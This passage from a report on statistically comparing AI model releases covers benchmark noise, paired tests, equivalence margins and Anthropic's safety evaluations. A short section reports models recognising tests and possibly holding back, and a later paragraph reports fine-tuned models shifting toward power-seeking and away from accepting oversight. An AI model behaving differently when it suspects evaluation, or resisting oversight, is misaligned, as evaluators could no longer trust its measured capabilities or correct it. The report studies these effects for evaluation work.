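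Faulty tasks make scores harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. A task that rejects correct solutions lowers the highest score a model can reach without cheating, and one that accepts wrong solutions inflates scores.

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, reports a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model would succeed half of the time. Length is how long the task takes a human expert. When a model nears the ceiling of METR's tasks, the estimate becomes very wide rather than levelling off. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable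 with its current tasks. The problem persisted in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, described the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is taking a test may behave differently, for example by holding back. In the addendum, Anthropic reports slightly more signs of suspicion in Opus 4.1 than in Opus 4, but only when the cues were clear, and calls this concerning because it could make the assessments less valid. Zvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found Opus 4.8 more likely than Opus 4.7 to say it might be in a test, while another measure suggested the opposite.

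These measures of suspicion don't show whether any score changed. But if a new release recognises tests more often than the reference model, running the two side by side will not correct for that difference. A developer should at least report both models' recognition rates alongside their scores.

### Running the reference model again

The main remedy is to run the reference model alongside the new release, in the same week, with the same harness, resource limits and grader. The developer should alternate between the two models and spread the runs over several days, so that a busy hour or a slow server affects both. Anthropic took this approach for part of the Opus 4.1 addendum. It had updated its automated auditor and scoring criteria, so it used the new versions to generate and score 1,160 simulated conversations with each of Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

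The developer then compares the reference model's fresh score with its stored one. Suppose the reference model scored 30% last time and scores 36% today, while the new release scores 38%. About 6 points of the apparent 8-point gain then come from the test and 2 from the model, give or take the noise in each score. After a change of 6 points, the developer should also find out what happened to the test.

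The developer should also keep a frozen set of tasks and local copies of everything the tasks use. Terminal-Bench 2.0 froze its software environments, but nine of its tasks relied on outside material that later changed. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1 and ran the same agents on both versions. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained 12.1 points without any change to the model. The developer needs to keep the frozen set private, and should add harder tasks to the evaluation before scores on the old ones reach the ceiling.

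When a test has to change, the developer should run the same models on the old and new versions before retiring the old one. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a change to both the tasks and the harness. To isolate the effect of the harness, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in the old one. With both changes, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the change in tasks and to run-to-run noise. Because some estimates rose and others fell, no single conversion factor could turn old scores into new ones.

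Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show which old results remain usable. A change in the first number means the agents must be rerun, a change in the second means saved runs must be regraded, and a change in the third leaves old scores valid.

All of this depends on a record of every setting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what a developer should report for tests of chemical and biological ability, including the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, and the grading model and whether anyone checked it against other graders. For agents, the record should also give the resources that the system guarantees and the level at which it shuts a task down. Even a small error in the record can change the test someone else runs. Anthropic first published one setting for Opus 4.8 as a limit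 of 1 million tokens, then corrected it to an unlimited budget, so anyone who had copied the first version would have run a harder test.

The record should also list any tasks that did not run. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models. A model that passes 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

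### When the old model is no longer served

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks, partly because some were no longer available. For the oldest models, it kept the earlier estimates and joined them to the new trend. It had tested two other models on the new tasks before they were withdrawn. Outside testers should do the same and run models on any planned new tests while they still can. Developers can avoid this problem with their own models by keeping the weights and the software needed to run them.

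If only the grader has changed, a tester can apply the new grader to saved transcripts from the missing model. Otherwise, the tester can compare the two models through an intermediate one. If models A and B were both measured on the old test, and B and C are both measured on the new one, adding the two gains gives an estimate of the gain from A to C. The errors also accumulate. If each unpaired comparison has a standard error of 4.2 points, as in the worked example, the standard error of the sum is 5.9 points for two links and 8.4 for four. The sum will also be wrong if one of the harnesses favoured a particular model.

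An open-weight model can serve as a permanent control, because anyone with a copy can keep running it. If its score moves, the test has probably changed. But other models' scores may shift by a different amount. Anthropic found that extra computing resources helped every Claude model it tested, but not equally.

### When better elicitation raises the risk

Holding the harness fixed isolates the change in the model, but an attacker will use the best harness available. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, argues that much of the real-world progress in AI capabilities during 2025 came from harnesses such as Claude Code rather than from better models. A developer therefore needs to test both models in both harnesses. Suppose the worked example gives these results:

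| Model | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 36% |
| New release | 32% | 40% |

The new release gains 2 points over the reference model in the old harness and 4 in the new one, so it makes better use of the new tools than the reference model does. It is 10 points below the 50% threshold, measured in the new harness because that is what users will have. The reference model has also moved 6 points closer to the threshold since its full evaluation, without any new release. A developer that tested only in the old harness would miss this 6-point gain. Anthropic's policy at the time of Opus 4.1 accounted for such gains, and called for a new comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation work had accumulated.

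Choosing the best harness for each model can conflict with keeping the harness the same. METR selects a suitable harness for each model using a small set of development tasks before running the main test. This gives a better estimate of what a model can do, but a difference between two models may then partly reflect how well METR's staff tuned each harness. A fixed harness is better for detecting a change in the model, while the best result from any harness is better for judging how close the model is to a threshold.

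## Comparing two releases task by task

After running the reference model and a new release side by side, a developer can compare their average scores or their results on each task. The second method, a paired comparison, gives a smaller standard error from the same runs. It also shows which tasks the new release has started to pass or fail.

### Why pairing reduces the noise

A task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the next version too. If a test happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores come out low, but the difference between them hardly changes. The simplest formula for the standard error of a difference ignores this, because it assumes that each model took its own random set of tasks:

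unpaired standard error = √(A² + B²)

A and B are the standard errors of the two scores. Miller gives a paired version, which removes the luck that the two models share:

paired standard error = √(A² + B² − 2rAB)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results across the tasks. It is 1 if they pass exactly the same tasks, and 0 if one model's result on a task doesn't help predict the other's. In the worked example, each score has a standard error of 3 points. The table shows how the standard error of the difference and the minimum detectable effect change with r. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that a test will detect with a stated power. At 80% power, it is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference.

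| Correlation (r) | Standard error of the difference | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as unpaired) | 4.2 points | 11.9 points |
| 0.5 | 3.0 points | 8.4 points |
| 0.8 | 1.9 points | 5.3 points |
| 0.9 | 1.3 points | 3.8 points |

An analyst can calculate the paired standard error without working out r separately. The analyst subtracts one model's result from the other's on every task, then divides the standard deviation of the differences by the square root of the number of tasks.

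Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, with one run per task, the paired standard error is usually about the same as the standard error of a single score, which corresponds to an r of 0.5. In the worked example, pairing would therefore lower the standard error from 4.2 points to 3, but would raise the power to detect a 2-point gain only from 8% to 10%.

Pairing removes only the noise from the choice of tasks, so the randomness within each task limits how much it helps. If success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, single runs of two identical models would have a correlation (r) of only one third. Averaging several runs per task reduces this randomness, so it complements pairing. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison of single runs needs a difference of 11 points to reach significance.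 Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

### Related tasks and repeated runs

These formulas assume that the tasks are independent, but many tests contain groups of related tasks, such as several bugs from one software project. A release that gets better at that project may gain several tasks at once, and those gains are weaker evidence of general improvement than the same number of gains on unrelated tasks. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the results within each group first:

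clustered paired standard error = √(sum over groups of D²) / n

For each task, the analyst takes the difference between the two models' scores and subtracts the average difference over the whole test. D is the sum of these deviations within one group, and n is the number of tasks. If the deviations in a group mostly have the same sign, D is large and so is the standard error. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the standard error is close to the ordinary paired one.

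Correcting for clustering can make the standard error much larger. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller found that an Anthropic model's score on it had a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, the two standard errors were almost the same. In the worked example, if the 250 tasks formed 50 groups of five and the differences within a group had a correlation of 0.3, the paired standard error would rise from 3.0 to 4.4 points.

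Different wordings of one question also form a group. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tests two character traits, using 30 questions per trait and six wordings per question. That makes 180 prompts per trait, but Kaplan counts only the 30 questions as independent units in the statistics.

Repeated runs of a task are a group too. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out that an analyst who counts every rerun as new evidence can make any difference look significant by rerunning the same tasks. They average each model's runs on a task before comparing the models. Jarmak did the same after one agent setup led another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks. The leading setup was ahead by 0.300 on one task, and without that task it would have been slightly behind. She ran the family three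 times per setup but still had only five paired observations, and she concluded that the original result could not support a claim about the setups.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Before running a test, a developer should work out whether it can detect a change of the size that matters. Miller's formula for the number of independent tasks is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + S/K) / δ²

- δ is the smallest change that the developer wants to detect.
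- ω² is the variance, across tasks, of the true difference between the two models' success rates. It is small when the models find the same tasks hard.
- S is the within-task variance of the two models added together.
- K is the number of times each model attempts each task.

As before, 1.96 sets the limit for significance and 0.84 gives a power of 80%.

In Miller's first example, the models have no within-task randomness, so S is 0, and ω² is 1/9. Detecting a difference of 3 points then takes 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969 questions, and Miller concludes that a new test should have at least 1,000. However, Miller mistakenly derives the 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the models, when it corresponds to a correlation of one third. At 0.5, ω² would be 1/12 and about 727 questions would be enough.

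Solving the formula for δ gives the minimum detectable effect of a test that already exists:

δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + S/K) / n)

Miller applies this to a test of 198 questions, with the same ω² and a within-task variance of 1/6 for each model, so S is 1/3. The minimum detectable effect is 13.2 points if each model answers each question once and 7.5 points if each answers ten times (13.3 and 7.6 without intermediate rounding). With unlimited answers, it would still be 6.6 points.

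### More tasks or more runs

Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 attempts by each model. It could give each model 1,000 tasks once, or 100 tasks ten times. With n tasks and K attempts per task, the variance of the difference is ω²/n + S/(nK). The second term is the same for every split, because nK is always 1,000, but the first term shrinks as n grows. If a new task costs no more than a repeat, new tasks are the better choice.

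How much better depends on how similar the two models are. Miller's assumptions suit two fairly different models. At the other extreme, Wang compared two series of training checkpoints that started from the same model, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified. The standard error from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the standard error from within-task randomness, which makes ω² equal to S/36. The table gives the minimum detectable effect for both cases, with S at 1/3:

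| Split of 1,000 attempts per model | Miller's assumptions | Very similar models |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks, 1 run each | 5.9 points | 5.2 points |
| 500 tasks, 2 runs each | 6.6 points | 5.3 points |
| 250 tasks, 4 runs each | 7.8 points | 5.4 points |
| 100 tasks, 10 runs each | 10.6 points | 5.8 points |
| 50 tasks, 20 runs each | 14.2 points | 6.4 points |

A minor release and its predecessor probably fall between the two columns. The closer they are to the right-hand column, the less a developer loses by repeating its existing tasks.

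Good agent tasks are expensive to write, which is another reason to run each one several times. If writing a task costs as much as C pairs of runs (one run of each model), the best number of runs per model on each task is √(C × S/ω²). Under Miller's assumptions, S/ω² is 3, so the best number is 6 for a task that costs as much as 12 pairs of runs. But if the developer will use the task for ten releases, its writing cost per release falls to a tenth, and the best number drops to about 2.

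The developer can also give some tasks more runs than others. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of GPT-6 agents that control robots, ran the 23 tasks with the most variable scores in four layouts each and the other 19 in one layout each, then weighted all 42 tasks equally in the average. These 111 runs gave a steadier overall score than running every task three times, which would have taken 126 runs.

Running only part of a test to save money is riskier when two agents have similar scores. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public results to find how many tasks are needed to identify which of two agents scored higher on the full test. Huang allowed error rates of up to 5% and allowed up to a quarter of the comparisons to end undecided. On AppWorld, which tests agents that operate apps, 15% of the tasks were enough, and on tau-bench, which tests customer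 service, 25% were enough. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and on the related SWE-bench Lite even 95% were not enough.

### McNemar's test

When each model attempts each task once, the whole difference between their scores comes from the discordant tasks, those that exactly one of the two models passes. In the worked example, the results might look like this:

| | New release passes | New release fails |
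|---|---|---|
| **Reference model passes** | 50 | 25 |
| **Reference model fails** | 30 | 145 |

The reference model passes 75 of the 250 tasks (30%) and the new release passes 80 (32%). The two models have the same result on 195 tasks, so these add nothing to the difference. On the other 55, called discordant tasks, one model passes and the other fails. If the models were equally able, each discordant task would be as likely to favour one as the other. McNemar's test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be under that assumption.

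A fair coin gives 30 or more heads in 55 tosses about 30% of the time, so a split of 30 to 25 is no evidence of a gain. This probability is the p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed. It falls below 5% only if the new release wins at least 35 of the 55 discordant tasks, a net gain of 6 points. These p-values are one-sided, so they count only gains. A developer looking for changes in either direction should double them.

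The same net gain can be much stronger evidence when there are fewer discordant tasks. If the new release had gained five tasks and lost none, the score would still have risen by 2 points, but the p-value would be 3%. For larger numbers, a good approximation is:

z = (gains − losses) / √(gains + losses)

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software that does these calculations, using the exact coin-toss probabilities when there are fewer than 25 discordant tasks and an approximation otherwise. It requires each model's result on each task, which developers often do not publish. Chandrahas compared nine models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions, but had only their average scores and so could not pair the results by question. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, though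 a paired test might have shown whether these differences were real.

McNemar's test requires a single pass or fail for each task, so it does not work on averages of repeated runs. Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test for those. The analyst calculates the difference between the two models' averages on each task, then reverses the sign of each difference at random and recalculates the overall difference. The analyst repeats the random reversal thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of rounds in which the overall difference is at least as large as the real one.

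### Detecting a loss of 0.3 points

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon used McNemar's test to check whether cheaper ways of running a model make it worse. In one case, they ran Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B with part of its working memory stored at lower precision. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, the lower-precision version failed 310 questions that the original had passed and passed 254 that the original had failed. Its accuracy was therefore 0.47 percentage points lower, with a p-value of about 1%.

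The smallest loss they report as significant is 0.3 points, for the same model with five tests pooled. Out of 20,282 questions, the compressed version lost 453 and gained 395. The p-value is 2.5%, so two equally good versions would show a loss this large about once in 40 comparisons. The study made 17 comparisons, so this loss could be due to chance. A different compressed version of the same model lost 0.6 points, with 485 losses and 362 gains. Chance would produce a loss that large about once in 75,000 comparisons.

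This precision depends on the number of tasks, n, and the share of them that are discordant, d, because the standard error of the difference is roughly √(d/n). The team had more than 20,000 questions and a d of only 4%. The share was that low because they compared two copies of the same model, mostly on questions with short answers and at temperature 0. When they reran a smaller Llama model without modifying anything, only 1.3% of its results changed.

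Agents are much less consistent. For the median configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested on 500 tasks, the run-to-run standard deviation was 1.5 points, which implies that two runs of the same unchanged agent disagree on about 22% of the tasks. At that rate, the minimum detectable effects for single runs are:

| Comparison | Tasks | Discordant share | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
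| Kübler and colleagues, five tests pooled | 20,282 | 4% | 0.4 points |
| Agent test the size of SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 22% | 6 points |
| Worked example | 250 | 22% | 8 points |
| Small agent test | 50 | 22% | 19 points |

A single run of a 50-task test cannot show a change smaller than 2 points, because each task is worth 2 points. Detecting a 0.3-point change in an agent with single runs would take nearly 200,000 tasks. Even with repeated runs, tens of tasks are a small sample of the ability the test is meant to measure.

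Kübler and colleagues also suggest leaving out questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran a model ten times on MMLU-Pro and dropped the questions that it always passed or always failed. This nearly halved the test and kept 86% to 89% of the discordant questions in two later comparisons. The method makes sense for finding losses, but a developer looking for new dangerous abilities should not drop the tasks that the reference model always fails, because a new ability would appear on those tasks.

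### What an average hides

A small change in the average score can result from many large changes in opposite directions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to two pairs of small open models, ten times per model. The average rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. To find out which questions' success rates had really changed, Cacioli borrowed a method that clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has improved. The method divides the change in each question's success rate by the standard error of that change, and counts the change as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

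Between the two Qwen versions, accuracy reliably rose on 306 questions and reliably fell on 254. Half of these changes were of 90 percentage points or more, meaning the model went from almost always wrong to almost always right, or the reverse. For Llama, the paper gives two conflicting totals for changed questions, 426 (21% of the test) and 591 (30%). Llama 3.1 lost more questions than it gained in physics, and Qwen 3 did so in law, but both models improved in the other three subjects.

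This evidence has weaknesses. More than half of the questions could not show any change because both versions always passed or always failed them. Very high or very low scores in the first version also tend to move towards the middle in the second by chance. When Cacioli randomly swapped the version labels, the number of worsened questions for Qwen could reach 299, so the observed 254 is not clear evidence of real losses.

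Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, provide stronger evidence, and from minor releases of a leading commercial model. They put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate had moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant. When they randomly reshuffled the results between versions, this procedure almost never found a change. In the real data it found both gains and losses every time:

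| Update | Test | Change in average | Questions improved | Questions worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
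| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Xu and Wu found 457 reliable changes, including those in the direct step from GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol. Single runs would have been a poor way to find them. When Xu and Wu picked one run per model at random, the two models had the same result on half of the questions that had reliably changed. Of the questions with different results, 43% had not reliably changed.

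They chose tests on which many questions gave mixed results, so the shares would be lower on an easier or harder test. They also ran the three models one after another over two weeks instead of alternating between them, so a change in OpenAI's servers could have contributed. Some of the losses were in formatting rather than ability. The 3.9-point fall in following instructions shrank to 0.04 points under a looser scoring rule that ignored small formatting errors. A safety test should use the looser rule, since an attacker can easily fix the formatting of a dangerous answer.

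In a safety evaluation, losses on harmless tasks can offset gains on harmful ones. Suppose a release loses 12 tasks that involve scanning a network for known flaws and gains 12 that involve writing new attacks. The average score stays the same, and McNemar's test detects no difference because it compares the number of gains with the number of losses. But the model may now be able to do something that its safeguards were not designed for.

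The developer should therefore read through the tasks that the new release passed and the reference model failed, and look for a shared skill. Some of these passes will be luck, so both models need fresh runs on those tasks. If the reference model fails a task in all ten fresh runs, the new release has to pass about five of ten to give a p-value below 2%. With 50 runs of each model, six passes are enough, so the developer can detect a new ability that works only 12% of the time instead of half the time.

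A pattern that an analyst notices in the results also needs checking on new tasks. Kaplan trained models on harmful medical advice and tested them on seven traits. The overall score did not change, but two traits seemed to have shifted: how far a model seeks resources or power for itself, and whether it accepts human oversight. Because Kaplan had singled out these two only after seeing the results, Kaplan wrote new questions for them and retested the models. The shift towards self-interested answers appeared again.

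## Testing for no meaningful change, and choosing the model to compare with

Finding no significant difference between two releases does not show that they are equally capable. In the worked example, a paired comparison with one run per task misses the true gain of 2 points 90% of the time. A smaller test would miss it even more often, so a developer could get a reassuring result by testing less.

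To support a claim that nothing important has changed, the developer has to start from the opposite assumption, that the release has gained a meaningful amount of capability, and then look for data strong enough to reject it.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

Medical researchers use tests of this kind when a new drug is cheaper or easier to take than an existing one and only needs to work about as well. An equivalence test has four steps:

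1. Before collecting any data, the analyst chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter.
2. The analyst measures the difference between the two drugs, or the two models, and its standard error.
3. The analyst calculates a 90% confidence interval, which runs from 1.645 standard errors below the measured difference to 1.645 above it. Intervals calculated this way contain the true difference 90% of the time.
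4. The analyst declares the two equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero.

If the true difference is as large as the margin, this procedure will wrongly declare equivalence no more than 5% of the time.

A non-inferiority test is the one-sided version of an equivalence test. It shows that a new drug is not worse than the old one by more than the margin, so a much better drug also passes. For a dangerous capability, the direction is reversed. The developer needs to show that the new release is not better than the reference model by more than the margin, so only the upper end of the interval matters.

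Suppose the developer in the worked example chooses a margin of 5 points, and the new release then scores 2 points above the reference model. The conclusion depends on the standard error of the difference:

| Standard error | 90% confidence interval | Is the change significant? | Is the gain shown to be under 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 points | −2.9 to 6.9 | No | No |
| 1.3 points | −0.1 to 4.1 | No | Yes |
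| 0.5 points | 1.2 to 2.8 | Yes | Yes |

In the top row, the data are too weak to show whether the model has changed. In the bottom row, the model has improved, but by less than the developer decided would matter.

Showing that a change is small takes a lot of data. With a standard error of 3 points, two identical models would pass the one-sided test only about half of the time. They would almost never pass the two-sided test, because an interval 9.9 points wide would have to fit inside a band of 10. For a power of 80%, the one-sided test needs a standard error of:

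(margin − true gain) / (1.645 + 0.84)

That standard error is 2.0 points if the model has not changed, and 1.2 points if it has gained 2 points. Reducing the standard error from 3 points to 1.2 takes about six times as many tasks. The extra work falls on the developer who wants to skip a full evaluation, which is sensible.

A wide enough margin would let any release pass, so the developer should base it on what is at stake and fix it before the test. Drug researchers traditionally set the margin so that a new treatment must preserve a substantial proportion of the existing treatment's effect (Olivas-Martinez, Gao and Janes, 2025, *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives*). For a dangerous capability, the developer could set the margin as a share of the distance between the reference model and the threshold. In the worked example,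 that distance is 20 points, and the 5-point margin is a quarter of it. If the reference model were only 8 points from the threshold, a quarter would be 2 points.

### What the Opus 4.1 results can support

The addendum on Claude Opus 4.1 shows how a developer can rely on non-significant results. Anthropic ran only automated tests, with no uplift trials, expert red teaming or new testing by outside government partners. It gave most weight to the finding that Opus 4.1 "did not show significant differences" from Opus 4 on any of the tests meant to rule out abilities that would call for ASL-4, the next level of safeguards.

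On one of them, a test of creative biology, Opus 4.1 scored 0.48 and Opus 4 scored 0.47, each with a stated uncertainty of 0.09. If that figure is a 95% margin of error and the scores are treated as separate measurements, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.10 to 0.12. The test therefore could not exclude a gain of 12 points. A paired analysis might have narrowed the interval, but Anthropic published only the totals.

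The results on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, have the same problem. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 challenges and Opus 4 solved 16, where solving a challenge means passing it at least once in 30 attempts. Suppose that Opus 4.1 solved everything that Opus 4 did and two more. This is the strongest evidence of a gain that the totals allow, yet the exact p-value from McNemar's test, counting changes in either direction, is 0.5. Significance at 5% would take six gains and no losses, a rise of 17 points. (Five gains would be enough in a one-sided test.)

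The same data are equally poor evidence that little has changed. Two gains in 35 challenges are consistent with a true rate of gains as high as 17%. If Opus 4.1 also failed some challenges that Opus 4 had solved, the uncertainty is even larger. Anthropic had 30 attempts per challenge for each model, so publishing each model's success count on every challenge would have allowed a much more sensitive comparison.

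On a set of 42 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, the average number solved rose from 16.6 to 18.4. Anthropic's limit was 50%, or 21 problems. The gain of 1.8 problems, or 4.3 percentage points, is well within the normal noise for a test of this size. But it covered 41% of the distance between Opus 4's score and the limit, and two more gains of the same size would have raised the score to 22, above the limit.

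Anthropic had better arguments than the lack of a significant difference. Scores on four of the six computational biology tasks were still below the level that would begin to cause concern. Opus 4's full evaluation was also less than three months old, which left little time for gains to build up.

### The same measures in later releases

Opus 4.5 followed 111 days after Opus 4.1. Anthropic gave it a full evaluation, including an uplift trial, and some of its scores on automated AI research tasks were far higher:

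| Task | Limit | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code (best result) | 100× | 73× | 58× | 252× |
| Improving a weaker model's play in a text-based task (best score) | 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.425 | 0.975 |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 4× | 3.0× | 2.8× | 16.5× |
| Writing a compiler (advanced tests passed) | 90% | 9% | 7% | 69% |

Opus 4.1 scored slightly below Opus 4 on all four tasks, but the next release passed three of the four limits. Anyone projecting the trend from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 would have expected no progress. A minor release with no meaningful change is therefore weak evidence that the next release will show none.

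Changes in the tests make other trends harder to follow. Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the 45 hard SWE-bench problems, or 46.7%, which was just below the limit. The old set had 42 problems, so 21 would have been exactly half. For Cybench, Anthropic reported the average success rate per attempt, 82%, instead of the number of challenges solved at least once in 30 attempts. It also used 39 of the 40 challenges, whereas the addendum covered 35.

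The older model, Opus 4.1, could have averaged at most 59% on the 39 challenges, even if it always solved the 18 that it had solved at least once and the five missing from its test. The improvement to 82% is therefore probably real, unless it came from a change in the harness, but the published figures do not show its size.

In the uplift trial, experts with doctorates wrote a laboratory protocol in virology, with or without the model's help. Anthropic had set a limit of a twofold improvement in the average score. The group with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as a control group that had only the internet, compared with 1.82 times for Opus 4 in the earlier trial. Participants in the new trial had four days instead of two, and its control group also did better. Anthropic rightly compared each group with the control group from the same trial. If it had used the older control group, the result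 for Opus 4.5 would have been about 2.4, which is over the limit.

Once a model reaches the limits, the automated tests can no longer rule out a dangerous ability. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on a second set of AI research tasks, just over the limit of 0.6, and Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 18 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a similar survey and on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex work. Anthropic argues that the tests consist of short, well-defined tasks, unlike a researcher's job. That is a fair objection, but Anthropic replaced a limit fixed in advance with a judgement made after the scores were known.

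The evaluations for Opus 4.8 no longer included Cybench or the hard SWE-bench set. Anthropic measured hacking ability with four other tests, some of them new to its system cards. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of these tests. Anthropic had also reworded its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to describe a model that could "significantly help" an expert-backed team, and now describes one that can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists. Anthropic considers this a clarification and believes that its past conclusions hold under either wording. Even so, rewording a threshold can make a model seem closer to it or further from it when the model hasn't changed.

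As a result, nobody can trace an unbroken line from Opus 4 to Opus 5 on either test.

### Which earlier model to compare with

A developer can compare a new release with the previous release, with the last model that had a full evaluation, or with its most capable model. The choice matters more as measurements improve. Suppose the developer in the worked example has reduced the standard error of each difference to 0.5 points, and requires the upper end of the interval to stay below a margin of 5 points. The table shows the expected upper end:

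| Release | True score | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32% | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| Second | 34% | 2.8 points | 4.8 points |
| Third | 36% | 2.8 points | 6.8 points |
| Fifth | 40% | 2.8 points | 10.8 points |
| Tenth | 50% | 2.8 points | 20.8 points |

Every model passes when compared with the previous release, including the one that reaches the threshold. If the comparison is with the last fully evaluated model, the third release is almost certain to fail, and the developer would run a full evaluation while the model is still 14 points below the threshold. Better data do not fix the comparison between neighbouring releases, because they make small gains more likely to pass. With a standard error of 1.3 points, a true gain of 2 points would fail the test about a quarter of the time, so noise would probably force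 a full evaluation eventually. With a standard error of 0.5, each small gain passes almost every time.

A release has less in common with an older model than with the previous release, so pairing removes less of the noise. In the worked example, the standard error might be 1.3 points for neighbouring releases and 3.0 points for releases five steps apart. But the expected gain would grow from 2 points to 10, so the expected z would still rise from 1.5 to 3.3. Comparing with the previous release is still useful for finding which update brought a new ability.

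Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. It placed Opus 4.8 between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and concluded from this comparison that the risks remained low. It took the same approach with Opus 5. The reasoning is that if a stronger model's risks are acceptable, a weaker model should not add to them. This approach prevents small capability gains from carrying a model past the highest level the developer has assessed, and it avoids repeating a full evaluation for every weaker model.

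However, this comparison does not limit how much successive models can improve below that level. If the most capable model in the worked example scored 45%, a release could rise from 30% to 44% without prompting concern. That would be safe only if the developer had judged a score of 45% acceptable for the same users and with the same safeguards. Opus 4.8 was open to the general public and Mythos Preview was not, so Anthropic had to consider the extra risks of wider access separately. The comparison also has to cover each relevant ability, because a model that is weaker overall may be stronger at one dangerous task.

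The last fully evaluated model is the best main reference, because the developer has studied its risks directly and it stays the same until the next full evaluation. The most capable model can serve as an additional ceiling. Anthropic's policy in August 2025 used the last fully evaluated model. For Opus 4.1, that model was also the previous release, so comparing with the last fully evaluated model and comparing with the previous release gave the same answer. The two comparisons would have differed only if several releases in a row had gone without a full evaluation.

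### Bio-creep in drug trials

Drug researchers identified the danger of a moving reference long before AI developers faced it. Suppose each new drug only has to keep 80% of the effect of the one before. After five drugs, as little as 33% of the original effect may remain, even though every drug passed its trial. Researchers call this bio-creep. In a draft guideline, the European medicines regulator, EMA, distinguishes between showing that a drug works better than a placebo would and showing that it is no worse than an existing drug. Bio-creep can occur when each trial shows only the second.

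Bio-creep may be uncommon in practice. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of drug trials and found that it was rare unless the effect of the comparison drug changed from one trial to the next. This supports rerunning the reference model instead of relying on its stored score. But bio-creep may not be as rare across AI releases. New drugs can turn out better or worse than their predecessors, so some of the differences cancel, whereas AI developers intend every release to be more capable, so the changes mostly go in the same direction.

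### Simulations of updated medical software

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied a closer parallel in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. A manufacturer of diagnostic software keeps proposing new versions, and an automatic policy approves or rejects each one. The simulations measured the software's sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). To be approved, an update had to be better on at least one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

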